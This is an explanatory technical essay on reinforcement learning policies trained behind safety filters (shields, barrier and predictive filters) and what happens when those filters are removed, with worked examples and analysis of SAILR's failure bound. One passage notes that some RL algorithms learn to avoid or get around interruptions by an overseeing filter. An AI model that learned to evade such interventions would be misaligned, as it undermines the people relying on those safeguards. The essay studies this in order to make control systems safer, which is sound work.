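# Safety of reinforcement learning policies trained behind a shield and then run without it

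## What a safety filter does during training and what removing it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Some of the actions it tries can be unsafe, so engineers working with drones, robots or spacecraft often add a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or changes the unsafe ones so that the agent can practise without crashing.

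Engineers do not always want to keep the filter after training. A filter needs a model of its surroundings, which may be wrong or missing where the machine is deployed, and some filters must solve an optimisation problem at every step. One alternative is to train an agent behind a filter and then run it alone. Whether such an agent stays safe depends partly on the kind of filter and partly on what went into the training data each time the filter intervened.

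### How the agent learns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states (a drone's position and speed, say), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s. Safety is not part of these definitions, so a collision affects the return only through the rewards it brings or cuts off.

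Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose, so they can train on old data or on data from another controller. Q-learning is one example. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. This update works no matter what chose action a. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which handles continuous actions such as motor torques, is also off-policy.

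Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy. It collects a fresh batch of experience with the current policy, raises the probability of the actions that did better than expected, and discards the batch. To keep each change small, it compares an action's new probability with its probability when it was chosen, so it must store that earlier probability with every action. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested filters on an off-policy learner (SAC) and an on-policy learner (PPO) because they expected an action swapped by the filter to affect the two differently.

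### How a filter decides what to block

A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a filter that checked only one step ahead would often intervene too late. The main types of filter differ in how they look ahead.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The rule requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100), and that the valve, once switched, stay in its new position for at least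 three seconds. For closing, this last requirement is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

The method uses the rule and a coarse model of the tank to build a 602-state game between the agent and a hostile environment. An algorithm marks the states that already break the rule, then the states from which the environment can force a breach whatever the agent does, and keeps working backwards until there are no more states to mark. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to stay inside it. For the tank, this means the agent can't open the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 doesn't break the rule, but three seconds at 2 litres a second would raise it to 100, which does.

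The guarantee is absolute as long as the model is accurate. If the real inlet can deliver 3 litres a second, more than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. Size is also a problem, because the shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, as Alechina and Logan point out in their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*.

When wind, faulty sensors or other drivers make certainty impossible, a probabilistic shield uses a risk threshold instead. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) computes each action's risk as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after it, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, with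 δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and with δ = 0 it allows every action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) allows an action if the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most a fixed limit ε. The horizon h is finite because even an unlikely accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time. The limit applies separately to each decision, so an agent that takes the permitted risk at every step can exceed the limit overall, as the paper shows with a small example. Some violations are therefore normal even with a probabilistic shield on, and anyone counting violations after its removal should compare them with the number that occur under the shield rather than with zero.

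Aerospace engineers usually call a safety filter run time assurance. Its oldest form is the simplex filter, which has a simpler backup controller. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is inside a safe set, the action is executed; otherwise the backup controller takes over. Engineers can define the safe set in advance with inequalities (an explicit filter) or have the filter check safety by simulation (an implicit filter). Hamilton and colleagues use an implicit filter for a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian of upright. It simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller for up to 100 more, and switches to the backup controller if any simulated state is unsafe.

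A barrier filter makes the smallest change to a proposed action that keeps the system safe. It requires a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and it enforces dh/dt ≥ −α(h(s)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but the speed limit falls towards zero as it gets closer. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, h is its distance in metres, the action is its speed, and α(h) = h. At 2 metres the filter allows speeds up to 2 metres a second, so it reduces a proposed 3 metres a second to 2. At half a metre the limit is half a metre a second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as a projection, in which the filter executes the action with the smallest squared distance from the proposed one among all actions that satisfy the barrier condition. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022),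 in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this calculation is efficient when the action enters the equations of motion linearly, and that the hard part is finding h, especially among moving obstacles.

Predictive filters do not need a large safe set computed beforehand, an advantage that the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also lists. At each step, the filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must also keep every predicted state safe and end in a small region where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. The filter executes the first action and plans again. If no such plan exists, it continues with the previous one.

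Some recent filters replace parts of this process with neural networks. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a learned safety critic scores the robot's actions, and the filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for an acceptable action near the proposed one. If the search fails, a learned fallback policy takes over. Because these parts are learned, such a filter can make mistakes even when its designers have modeled the physics correctly.

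All of these filters can in principle act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive filter removes unsafe actions before the choice, usually by masking, which sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy gives 0.7 to "ahead", 0.2 to "left" and 0.1 to "right", and "ahead" is unsafe, the masked agent chooses "left" with probability 2/3. Without the mask, the same network chooses "ahead" with probability 0.7. A post-posed filter lets the agent choose first and, if necessary, substitutes a failsafe action, a random safe action or (for barrier and predictive filters) the nearest safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action.

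### What goes into the learner's data

Masking leaves the designer little to decide, because the agent never proposes a blocked action and the recorded action is the one that was executed. When the shield substitutes an action, the designer has to decide which action the learner trains on, the proposed one or the executed one, and with what reward. For example, when the tank is at 95 litres with the valve shut, the agent proposes "open", the shield keeps the valve shut, and the environment returns an ordinary reward r. There are several ways in the literature to record this step.

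| Method | What the learner stores | Name in Krasowski and colleagues | Name in Hamilton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, ordinary reward | "open" earned r | naive | RTA no punishment |
| Proposed action with an intervention penalty p | "open" earned r + p, with p negative | adaption penalty | RTA punishment |
| Executed action only (corrected-action training) | "shut" earned r | safe action | RTA corrected action |
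| Executed action plus penalised proposal | "shut" earned r; "open" earned r + p | both | none |
| Executed action plus an estimate for the blocked one | "shut" earned r; "open" would have earned an estimated reward and led to an estimated state | none | neural simplex architecture |

The first method credits "open" with a result that shutting the valve produced. Because this breaks the link between an action and its consequences, Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the executed action. But the data from corrected-action training then contain nothing about "open" at 95 litres. This training also conflicts with PPO, an on-policy method that assumes the current policy produced its own data, because the executed action may be one that the policy would almost never have picked. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect corrected-action training to suit off-policy learners better.

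*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) covers constant penalties, penalties proportional to the size of the correction, and penalties specific to a type of filter. A penalty gives the agent a reason to stop proposing "open" even though the filter keeps the tank from overflowing, and it is the most direct way to prepare an agent to run without the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues nonetheless concluded in 2017 that the shield must stay on after training with a penalty, because nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. They concluded the same for a variant that gives the proposed action the ordinary reward, under which the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions.

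Hamilton and colleagues described the fifth method but left it for future work, and their formulation fits only off-policy learners. The tank example also shows that a one-step estimate can miss danger. For "open" at 95 litres, the estimate gives a next level of at most 97, which is no violation. The danger comes two steps later, and the learner can learn about it only if its data extend that far.

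*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to model a safety filter mathematically. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the learner treats its corrections as part of how the environment responds, or it can be the last layer of the policy network, so that gradients pass through it. Removing the filter changes the environment in the first case and removes a layer of the trained policy in the second.

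Many designers intend the safety filter to be permanent. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term and the filter stays in place at deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) likewise gives a guarantee for the policy and filter together. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead combines a barrier filter during training with a barrier term in the reward so that a humanoid robot can walk without a filter at run time.

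### The removal test

To test whether a policy depends on its filter, experimenters freeze its learning and run it on the same task with and without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues did this 100 times for each finished agent, and also at intervals during training. They count an agent as dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly without the filter. The same test applies to action masks. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, also evaluated policies with the mask removed, although their mask blocked moves that break a game's rules rather than physically dangerous ones.

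To tell whether filtered training caused a policy's safety violations, we need to compare the policy with an agent trained from scratch without a filter, under the same reward. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a policy breaks the safety rule in 0 of 100 episodes with its filter and in 20 without it. The difference shows that the filter prevented violations at run time, but it doesn't explain why the policy commits them without the filter. If the agent trained without a filter also breaks the rule in 20 episodes, the task and the reward are enough to explain the violations. If it breaks the rule in 2, the filtered agent failed to learn something because the filter kept it from breaking the rule during training.

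An agent trained without a filter may do just as badly. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward on a grid with lava but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The agents that Krasowski and colleagues trained without a filter also kept committing violations after their performance levelled off.

An agent penalised for each filter intervention has a reason to avoid danger, so comparing it with an unfiltered agent that has no penalty would overstate the filter's benefit. Hamilton and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of unfiltered agent, one on the plain reward and one with an added penalty for breaking a safety constraint. Even the second is not a perfect match, because its penalty comes after the constraint is broken, while an intervention penalty comes when the agent proposes an unsafe action.

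The rest of the set-up also has to match. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier safe-learning studies, they found that filtered agents started from easier positions, unfiltered agents had to learn to recover from crashes, and only the new method was tuned. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they corrected these differences. They also trained ten agents per configuration from different random seeds, because agents came to depend on the filter under some seeds but not others.

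The choice of measure also matters, because some studies count unsafe steps and others count unsafe episodes. A drop in task success is different from both, since a drone that hovers at its starting point fails its task without breaking any rule.

Some safety rules depend on past actions. The tank's valve, for example, may move only if at least three seconds have passed since it last moved. The shield tracks that time, but it cannot be inferred from the water level, so a policy that receives only the level cannot reliably obey the rule once the shield is gone, however well it has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues assume a learner that can take the shield's internal state as an extra input. A fair test of such a learner without the filter must keep updating that state while letting every action through.

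## Why a filtered agent may never learn to avoid blocked actions

A delivery robot might have a route past ten ledges. At each ledge it can go ahead and fall over the edge, or turn and stay on the route. Turning has a value of 10. During training, a shield blocks "ahead" and makes the robot turn instead, so it never falls. Once the shield is removed, whether the robot falls depends on the value it has learned for "ahead", which depends on what the designer stored each time the shield intervened.

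### Replaced actions with the ordinary reward

Suppose the learner stores the proposed action with the ordinary reward, as if the robot had gone ahead and survived. Krasowski and colleagues write out what this does to the decision process the agent is learning. Safe actions keep their own transition probabilities and rewards, and unsafe actions take on those of the replacement. If the filter always substitutes the same action b, every blocked action a in state s has the value

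Q(s, a) = r(s, b) + γ Σ T(s, b, s′) V(s′) = Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, T(s, b, s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′. The fall doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. "Ahead" is worth 10 because "turn" is worth 10, and more training only makes that estimate more precise.

The two actions have equal values, so the reward doesn't determine which one the robot chooses. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for randomness and aims for a policy in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. Actions with equal values then get equal probabilities, so the robot proposes "ahead" half the time. With the shield on, this doesn't reduce the reward. Without it, the chance of getting past all ten ledges is 0.5¹⁰, so the robot falls in about 99.9% of episodes.

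When an agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, tiny estimation errors break the tie between actions. If its network treats all ledges alike, it makes the same choice at every one. About half of the robots trained this way would fall at the first ledge and the other half would never fall, so a researcher who trained only one could report either result.

A blocked action is worth exactly as much as the best safe action only if the shield's replacement is as good as that safe action. Suppose turning is worth 10, the robot can also back up, which is worth 4, and the shield replaces "ahead" with a random safe action. "Ahead" is then worth 7, the average of 10 and 4, and the robot learns to turn without any penalty. A backup controller that performs poorly has a similar effect. A filter that interferes as little as possible is usually better, but it gives the agent the least reason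 to stop proposing unsafe actions.

The replacement action can also be better than any the agent could choose itself. Krasowski and colleagues mention failsafe controllers that use continuous actions while the agent chooses from a short discrete list. If such a controller could take the corner at a value of 12, the robot would do best to propose "ahead" at every ledge so that the controller takes over.

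In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed the general case in which the executed action can differ from the chosen one. They found that some common algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others go to various lengths to avoid changes that reduce their reward. They point out that developers can use these differences to keep an agent from learning to get around interruptions. But an agent that ignores interventions is a problem if the filter will later be removed, because it has no reason to avoid the dangerous actions that the filter blocks.

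This problem matters only in states that the policy reaches. A pendulum agent is rewarded for keeping the pendulum upright, which also keeps it away from the limit where a filter would act. Krasowski and colleagues ran their trained pendulum agents for 30 episodes with the filter on. Agents that had trained with the ordinary reward behind a projection filter, which executes the nearest safe action, needed an intervention at 3% of steps or fewer. The problem causes trouble when the task rewards moving towards danger, as when a shortcut runs along a ledge.

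### Barrier filters and flat values

A barrier filter maps every proposal beyond its boundary to the boundary. The robot driving towards a wall has a speed limit equal to its distance from the wall, so at 2 metres, proposals of 2, 3 and 30 metres a second all result in a speed of 2. If the robot is rewarded for speed, the value rises as the proposal increases to 2 and is flat beyond that. A learner with continuous actions improves its policy by following the slope of the value, which is zero past the boundary.

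Other parts of training can push proposals further past the boundary, even though the flat stretch itself does not. If the robot has learned to drive fast in open space, its network may also propose high speeds near the wall, where nothing corrects them. A bonus for randomness widens the spread of proposals, and the extra spread past the boundary doesn't lower the reward. Passing gradients through the filter doesn't correct the proposals either, because the executed speed is min(u, 2) for a proposal u, and its derivative is zero whenever u is above 2.

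Even a small overshoot can cause a collision. Suppose the trained robot proposes 0.1 metres a second more than the limit at every distance. Without the filter, its distance h from the wall follows dh/dt = −h − 0.1. Starting at 2 metres, it touches the wall after ln 21 ≈ 3 seconds. A robot that proposes 10% more than the limit would break the barrier condition at every moment and still never reach the wall, because its speed would go to zero along with the distance. So we can't predict from the size of the overshoot alone whether removing the filter will cause a crash.

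A policy's drift toward blocked actions can sometimes be spotted before the filter is removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* describes chattering, in which a controller keeps proposing actions that would violate a constraint and the filter keeps blocking them, making the motion jerky. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projecting an action to the edge of the safe set often leaves a smaller range of safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none, so the agent relies on the filter more and more.

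### Actions removed from the menu

With a mask, the robot never proposes "ahead" at a ledge, so it never stores any experience of that action there. In masked Q-learning, the maximum in the update is also taken over safe actions only. The value of "ahead" at a ledge is therefore never corrected or used to update other values.

The same holds for a policy network. The network gives each action a score z. The masked probability of a safe action is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all safe actions. At the ledges, the score of "ahead" doesn't occur in this formula, so its gradient is zero. The score can still change, because the network uses the same weights for all states. If going ahead is right almost everywhere on the route, training in those states will probably raise the score at the ledges too.

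Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a shielded agent may treat unsafe actions as safe alternatives and include them in its final policy, because the shield blocks those actions and the agent doesn't get the negative reward that an unshielded agent would.

### What an intervention penalty changes

With an intervention penalty p, the value of "ahead" becomes 10 + p. If p is −1, "ahead" is worth 9 and "turn" is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to turn. In theory any negative p makes "turn" worth more, but in practice the penalty has to be larger than the errors in the value estimates.

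The penalty also has to be large compared with any bonus for randomness. For soft actor-critic with penalty p and temperature τ, the odds of "turn" against "ahead" are exp(p/τ). At a temperature of 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the robot proposing "ahead" 38% of the time, and reducing this to 1% takes a penalty of about 0.92. Even then, the chance of a fall without the shield is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten ledges and 63% over a hundred. To keep it below 1% over ten ledges, the robot could propose "ahead" only about once in a thousand times. Testers can avoid this risk by running the policy's most likely action instead of sampling from it, though errors in how the policy ranks actions would remain.

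The form of the penalty matters when actions are continuous. A constant penalty creates a step at the boundary but leaves the value flat beyond it, so an agent that proposes 30 metres a second has no slope to follow back to 2. A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, which worked best for the drones in *Safety Filtering While Training*, does provide a slope, but the slope flattens as the proposal approaches the limit. With a weight of 1, an overshoot of 0.1 is penalised by only 0.01, although an overshoot of that size was enough to drive the robot into the wall in three seconds.

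The agent can't learn from a penalty how bad the danger is, because the designer chooses the number, as with the 9 in our example. If a fall really has a value of −100, the robot doesn't know it, and it ranks going over the edge above backing up, which is worth 4. This does no harm while "turn" is available, but if a crate blocks the turn after deployment, the robot's next choice is to go ahead. A robot that had fallen a few times while training in simulation without a shield would back up.

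The agent also gets no practice in recovering from a mistake. The drones in *Safety Filtering While Training* broke a constraint at about 0.2% of training steps with the filter on, compared with 83% for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. The researchers also started training episodes only from states that the filter could certify as safe. Both measures protect a real drone, but they leave the policy with almost no training in what to do if a gust of wind pushes the drone past a limit when the filter is off. This matters most for rules that an agent can break and then obey again, such as a speed limit, and not for crashes, which it can't recover from.

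Könighofer and colleagues tested informed shields, which give a negative reward for every action the shield blocks, even if the agent didn't choose it. A mask gives the agent no such feedback. In most of their experiments with a two-player version of the game Snake, the final policies were still less safe than those of agents trained without a shield. If ranking the actions were the only problem, informed shields should have solved it. The agents may also have lacked experience of danger, but the result could also be explained by a penalty that was too small or a network that didn't apply the penalty to new positions.

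There are two other ways to record an intervention. Storing the executed action along with the penalised proposal produces the same values, 10 and 9, and adds a new record for "turn" at every intervention. Storing an estimated outcome for the blocked action could give "ahead" a value close to its true value of −100, because the danger at a ledge is only one step away.

### Corrected actions for an off-policy learner

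In corrected-action training, the learner stores only "turn, 10" after each intervention at a ledge, so its value for "ahead" there is either the network's initial estimate or an extrapolation from other states.

Suppose the learner's estimate for "ahead" at a ledge starts at 12. The robot proposes "ahead", the shield makes it turn, and the learner confirms that "turn" is worth 10. The estimate for "ahead" stays at 12, so the robot keeps proposing it at every ledge, however long it trains. Without the shield, it falls at the first ledge. If the estimate starts at 0 instead, the robot proposes "turn" every time and passes all ten ledges without help. The two robots may have trained on identical data, and neither has learned anything about falling.

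The error can also spread. Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of the state before the ledge using the highest action value at the ledge, which is now 12 instead of 10. The robot therefore overrates every route that leads past a ledge and visits ledges more often than it should. A masked learner prevents this by taking the maximum over safe actions only, but its value for "ahead" is still wrong when the shield is removed.

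Whether the untested action looks good or bad can depend on details that seem unrelated to safety. If every step gives a negative reward, all the true values are negative, and an initial estimate of 0 makes the untested action look best. If the rewards are positive, the same initial estimate makes it look worst. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the reward of their pendulum so that most rewards would be positive, because an agent that mostly collects negative rewards can gain by ending the episode early. A change like this could also affect how safe the agent is without its filter. With neural networks, the initial estimate matters less than extrapolation, and on a route where "ahead" is usually right, I expect extrapolation to give the untested action a value closer to 12 than to 0.

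Soft actor-critic adds another difficulty because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, it assigns higher values to state-action pairs it hasn't explored. Normally the agent would try these pairs and learn their actual value, but a filter keeps the unsafe ones unexplored.

### Corrected actions for an on-policy learner

On-policy methods such as PPO build on the policy gradient. If J is the expected return of a policy π with parameters θ, then

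∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)],

where the advantage A(s, a) is the amount by which action a does better than the policy's average in state s. The expectation assumes that a is drawn from π itself. In corrected-action training, a is drawn from the combination of policy and filter, and the formula no longer gives the gradient of anything the designer wants to improve.

The ledge shows what goes wrong. Let the robot propose "ahead" with probability q and "turn" with probability 1 − q, and let x be the score that the network gives to "turn". The derivative of log π with respect to x is q for "turn" and −(1 − q) for "ahead". Now suppose the learner misjudges the value of the state, so that every advantage is off by the same amount c. If the data come from the policy, the errors cancel on average:

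(1 − q) · q · c − q · (1 − q) · c = 0.

If the data contain only "turn", nothing cancels, and the average push is q · c. When c is negative, the learner lowers the probability of turning, even though turning was correct and the shield did it every time. If the value estimate is perfect, c is zero, so the probability of "ahead" doesn't change.

The mismatch can be much larger with continuous actions. Under a Gaussian policy, an executed action five standard deviations from the mean pulls on the mean five times as hard as an action one standard deviation away. PPO typically stops gaining from an update once the action's probability has changed by more than 20%. The distant action reaches this limit after the mean moves only about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for the closer one. If the advantage is negative, the update instead pushes the mean strongly away from the safe action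 and further into the unsafe region.

In many settings, reweighting each record by how likely the policy was to choose its action can correct a mismatch like this. That doesn't work with a projection filter, because the filter moves all unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe set. A single action there then has positive probability, while a continuous policy gives any single action a probability of zero.

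Storing the proposed action avoids the mismatch. The filter then counts as part of the environment, the data come from the policy, and the gradient is correct for an agent that will always have its filter. But "ahead" and "turn" are then tied again, because they have the same advantage.

Training on corrected actions can have a large effect, as Krasowski and colleagues found with pendulum agents. PPO agents trained this way behind a projection filter needed an intervention at 76% of steps with continuous actions and at 28% with discrete ones, while three off-policy algorithms trained the same way needed almost none. The effect on PPO also varied by task when the filter substituted random safe actions instead. Agents trained on corrected actions still did well on the pendulum, but this training clearly hurt PPO on a simulated drone. All of these tests kept the filter on, so they show how much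 the agents relied on it, not what would have happened without it.

### What removal tests should find

If agents depend on filters because blocked actions and their replacements are tied in value, then agents trained with the ordinary reward should vary a lot between random seeds and do worst on tasks that pull them towards the boundary. A pendulum task would be a poor test for this problem. Barrier filters should produce more dependence than filters that switch to a clumsy backup controller, because a clumsy backup lowers the agent's reward and so indirectly penalizes blocked actions.

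Penalties should reduce violations without eliminating them. The remaining violations should be more common in longer episodes, which pass more blocked states, so studies that count unsafe episodes are hard to compare when their tasks differ in length. If violations keep falling as the penalty grows, the agents probably had a ranking problem. If they level off above zero, a lack of experience is more likely.

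Corrected-action training is likely to go wrong in different ways for PPO and off-policy agents. PPO agents should often have trouble even with the filter on, so frequent interventions would be an early warning. Off-policy agents could look perfect with the filter on, because it corrects every bad proposal, and then do very well or very badly without it.

The most direct test would be to check where violations occur. If the filter kept the agent from learning to avoid blocked actions, violations should begin in states where the filter used to intervene, and for rules that allow recovery, one violation should tend to lead to more. If violations are just as common in states where the filter never had to act, the cause is more likely to be the task, the reward or too little training.

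## What has been proved about the policy without its filter

Most proofs about safety filters cover a policy that still has its filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) is an exception. It introduces SAILR, a method that trains an agent behind a filter, and proves a bound on how often the trained policy fails after the filter is removed.

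### When SAILR intervenes

SAILR needs a backup policy μ and an estimate of danger. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated probability of eventually failing if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on, with later failures discounted. Let Q̄(s, μ) be the same estimate if the backup policy takes over immediately. The filter blocks a when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. The left side is an advantage: it measures how much more dangerous the action is than handing over control.

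Suppose the delivery robot has a 30% chance of falling if it goes ahead and a 2% chance if the backup policy takes over. The difference is 28 percentage points, so a filter with a 5-point threshold blocks "ahead". Now suppose the robot has slid onto ice, where it has a 90% chance of falling whatever it does. A filter that blocked every action above a fixed risk would block everything there, but SAILR's rule does not intervene, because the backup policy would do no better. For the same reason, the backup policy has to be safe only from the states where episodes start.

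The estimates don't have to be exact, but they mustn't be too optimistic. Wagener and colleagues call a rule σ-admissible if, for every safe state and every action,

Q̄(s, a) + σ ≥ γ E[Q̄(s′, μ)],

where s′ is the next state and the estimate for a failed state is 1. The danger estimate before a step can't be lower than the discounted average estimate after it, except by the slack σ. If the rule rates a step as harmless and the step leads somewhere the backup policy often fails, σ is large.

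### What the agent learns from an intervention

When the filter blocks a proposed action, the backup policy takes over and the real robot carries on, but in the learner's data the episode ends there. The proposed action receives a fixed penalty R̃ and leads to an artificial state with zero reward that the agent can never leave. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this altered problem, and Wagener and colleagues used PPO. Storing the action the policy proposed avoids the mismatch that training on corrected actions causes for PPO.

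Ending the episode makes the penalty much more effective. With an ordinary intervention penalty of −1, "ahead" at a ledge was worth 9 and "turn" was worth 10, a gap of 1. In SAILR's altered problem, the gap is 11 because "ahead" is worth −1, since the agent also loses everything it would have earned later.

An agent that solves the altered problem perfectly never proposes a blocked action, however small the penalty, but only if the filter allows at least one action in every state. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions partial when it meets this condition. Their own rule meets it whenever η is zero or more, because the action with the lowest danger estimate can't have a higher estimate than the backup policy. If the backup policy can do things that the agent can't, such as pulling a kill switch, the designer has to assume that the condition holds.

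In one counterexample, an agent can move to a state with no reward, or collect a reward of 1 by moving to a dead end, where the only action leads to failure and the filter blocks it. With a penalty of −1 for the blocked action and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving to the dead end has a value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the best policy goes there. The filter prevents the failure every time during training, but the agent fails every time without it.

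A larger penalty solves this case, but the penalty needed grows with the delay before the dead end. If the dead end comes T steps after the reward, the penalty must exceed 1/γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, that is 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps and 20 for 300, so no fixed penalty works for every task.

### The bound without the filter

Imagine running a finished policy twice from the same start with the same random events, once with the filter and once without. The two runs are identical until the filter first blocks a proposal. If it never does, the unfiltered run fails only if the filtered run fails too. If it does, assume the worst, that the unfiltered run fails. So, over any number of steps,

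P(failure without the filter) ≤ P(failure with the filter) + P(at least one blocked proposal).

Wagener and colleagues prove this inequality, the core of their result, by comparing the probabilities of trajectories. The bound is exact for the robot at the ledges, where every blocked action would have caused a fall, so it rises with the number of ledges just as the chance of falling does. It overestimates the danger when blocked actions are only sometimes fatal.

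The main theorem replaces the right-hand side with quantities that describe the rule and the training. Slightly simplified, it is

F ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε/|R̃|.

F is the policy's probability of failing without the filter, averaged over episode lengths with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step. The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting states, so the theorem guarantees safety only relative to the backup policy.

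The second term adds up the small risks that the filter allows at each step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task, 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A slack of 0.001 can therefore raise the failure probability by as much as 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, where the bound is trivial because a probability cannot exceed 1.

In the third term, ε is the gap between the policy's return in the altered problem and the best possible return there. A blocked proposal lowers an episode's return by at least |R̃|, discounted, so a policy within ε of the best has a proposal blocked with probability at most ε/|R̃|. This term is zero for a perfectly trained policy.

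### Removing the filter in SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first is a point that earns reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but must stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so seeking more reward takes it towards the limit. Its backup policy brakes. The second is the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed and must keep one of its links at a height between 0.4 and 1.

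The SAILR paper compares its method with three others that treat safety as a limit on expected cost. The first is constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The second is PPO with a penalty for violations that is adjusted during training, the closest match to an unfiltered agent with a safety penalty. The third is the second with a learned filter added. Each method was run with ten random seeds on the point robot and eight on the half-cheetah. The paper plots how often the finished policies broke the safety rule when run without the filter, but does not tabulate the rates.

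The point robot experiments tested danger estimates from a neural network, a simulation with the robot's correct mass, and a simulation with half that mass. All three versions had higher returns than the comparison methods, committed fewer violations during training, and were safer without the filter.

The version with the wrong mass is a hard test because a robot at its top speed of 2 needs a distance of 2 to stop, but the faulty model predicts 1 and so overestimates how safe braking is. The designers had allowed for such errors with a penalty that starts to rise at a distance of 0.5 from the limit. When they penalized only actual violations, the faulty model led to a growing number of violations during training, and both the return and the safety of the unfiltered policy deteriorated. In that setting, only the version with the correct model combined high return with safe training.

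The clearest warning came from the half-cheetah. One rule used a correct model to predict the height of the link one step ahead, and ended the episode if the height would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. Agents trained with this rule committed no violations during training but were "consistently unsafe in deployment". Policies trained with a second rule, which planned 16 steps ahead, were consistently safe when run without the rule, and their returns were comparable to CPO's.

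Wagener and colleagues think that the one-step rule probably failed because it wasn't partial, since it would let the runner reach postures from which every action breaks the limit, like the dead end in their counterexample. Their tests with different penalties support this. Any nonzero penalty was enough with the planning rule, while the one-step rule needed a fairly large one. Under both rules, larger penalties made the unfiltered policies safer but lowered their returns.

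The theorem doesn't explain the good results, though. The planning rule used a threshold of η = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, which makes the second term 20. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. A sharper formula inside the proof still allows a failure probability of 0.95, even with a perfect backup policy and no estimation error. For the neural-network version on the point robot, which used η = 0.08, the sharper formula allows 0.89. A plausible explanation for the policies' safety is that training episodes ended at each intervention. The experiments can't confirm this because they didn't include agents that trained behind the same filter but continued the episode after an intervention.

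### Guarantees for the policy and filter together

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, from October 2025, addresses a different worry, that a filter limits how well an agent can eventually perform. It assumes a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which staying safe forever is possible. The theorem has three parts:

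- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

These results don't constrain what the policy proposes. If the perfect filter replaces "ahead" with "turn" at every ledge, the two proposals have equal value, so a robot that always proposes "ahead" there is still optimal under the theorem. The theorem's safety guarantee holds even for a policy that picks actions at random, so it can't be evidence that the policy has learned anything about safety. The paper recommends deploying the policy with its filter.

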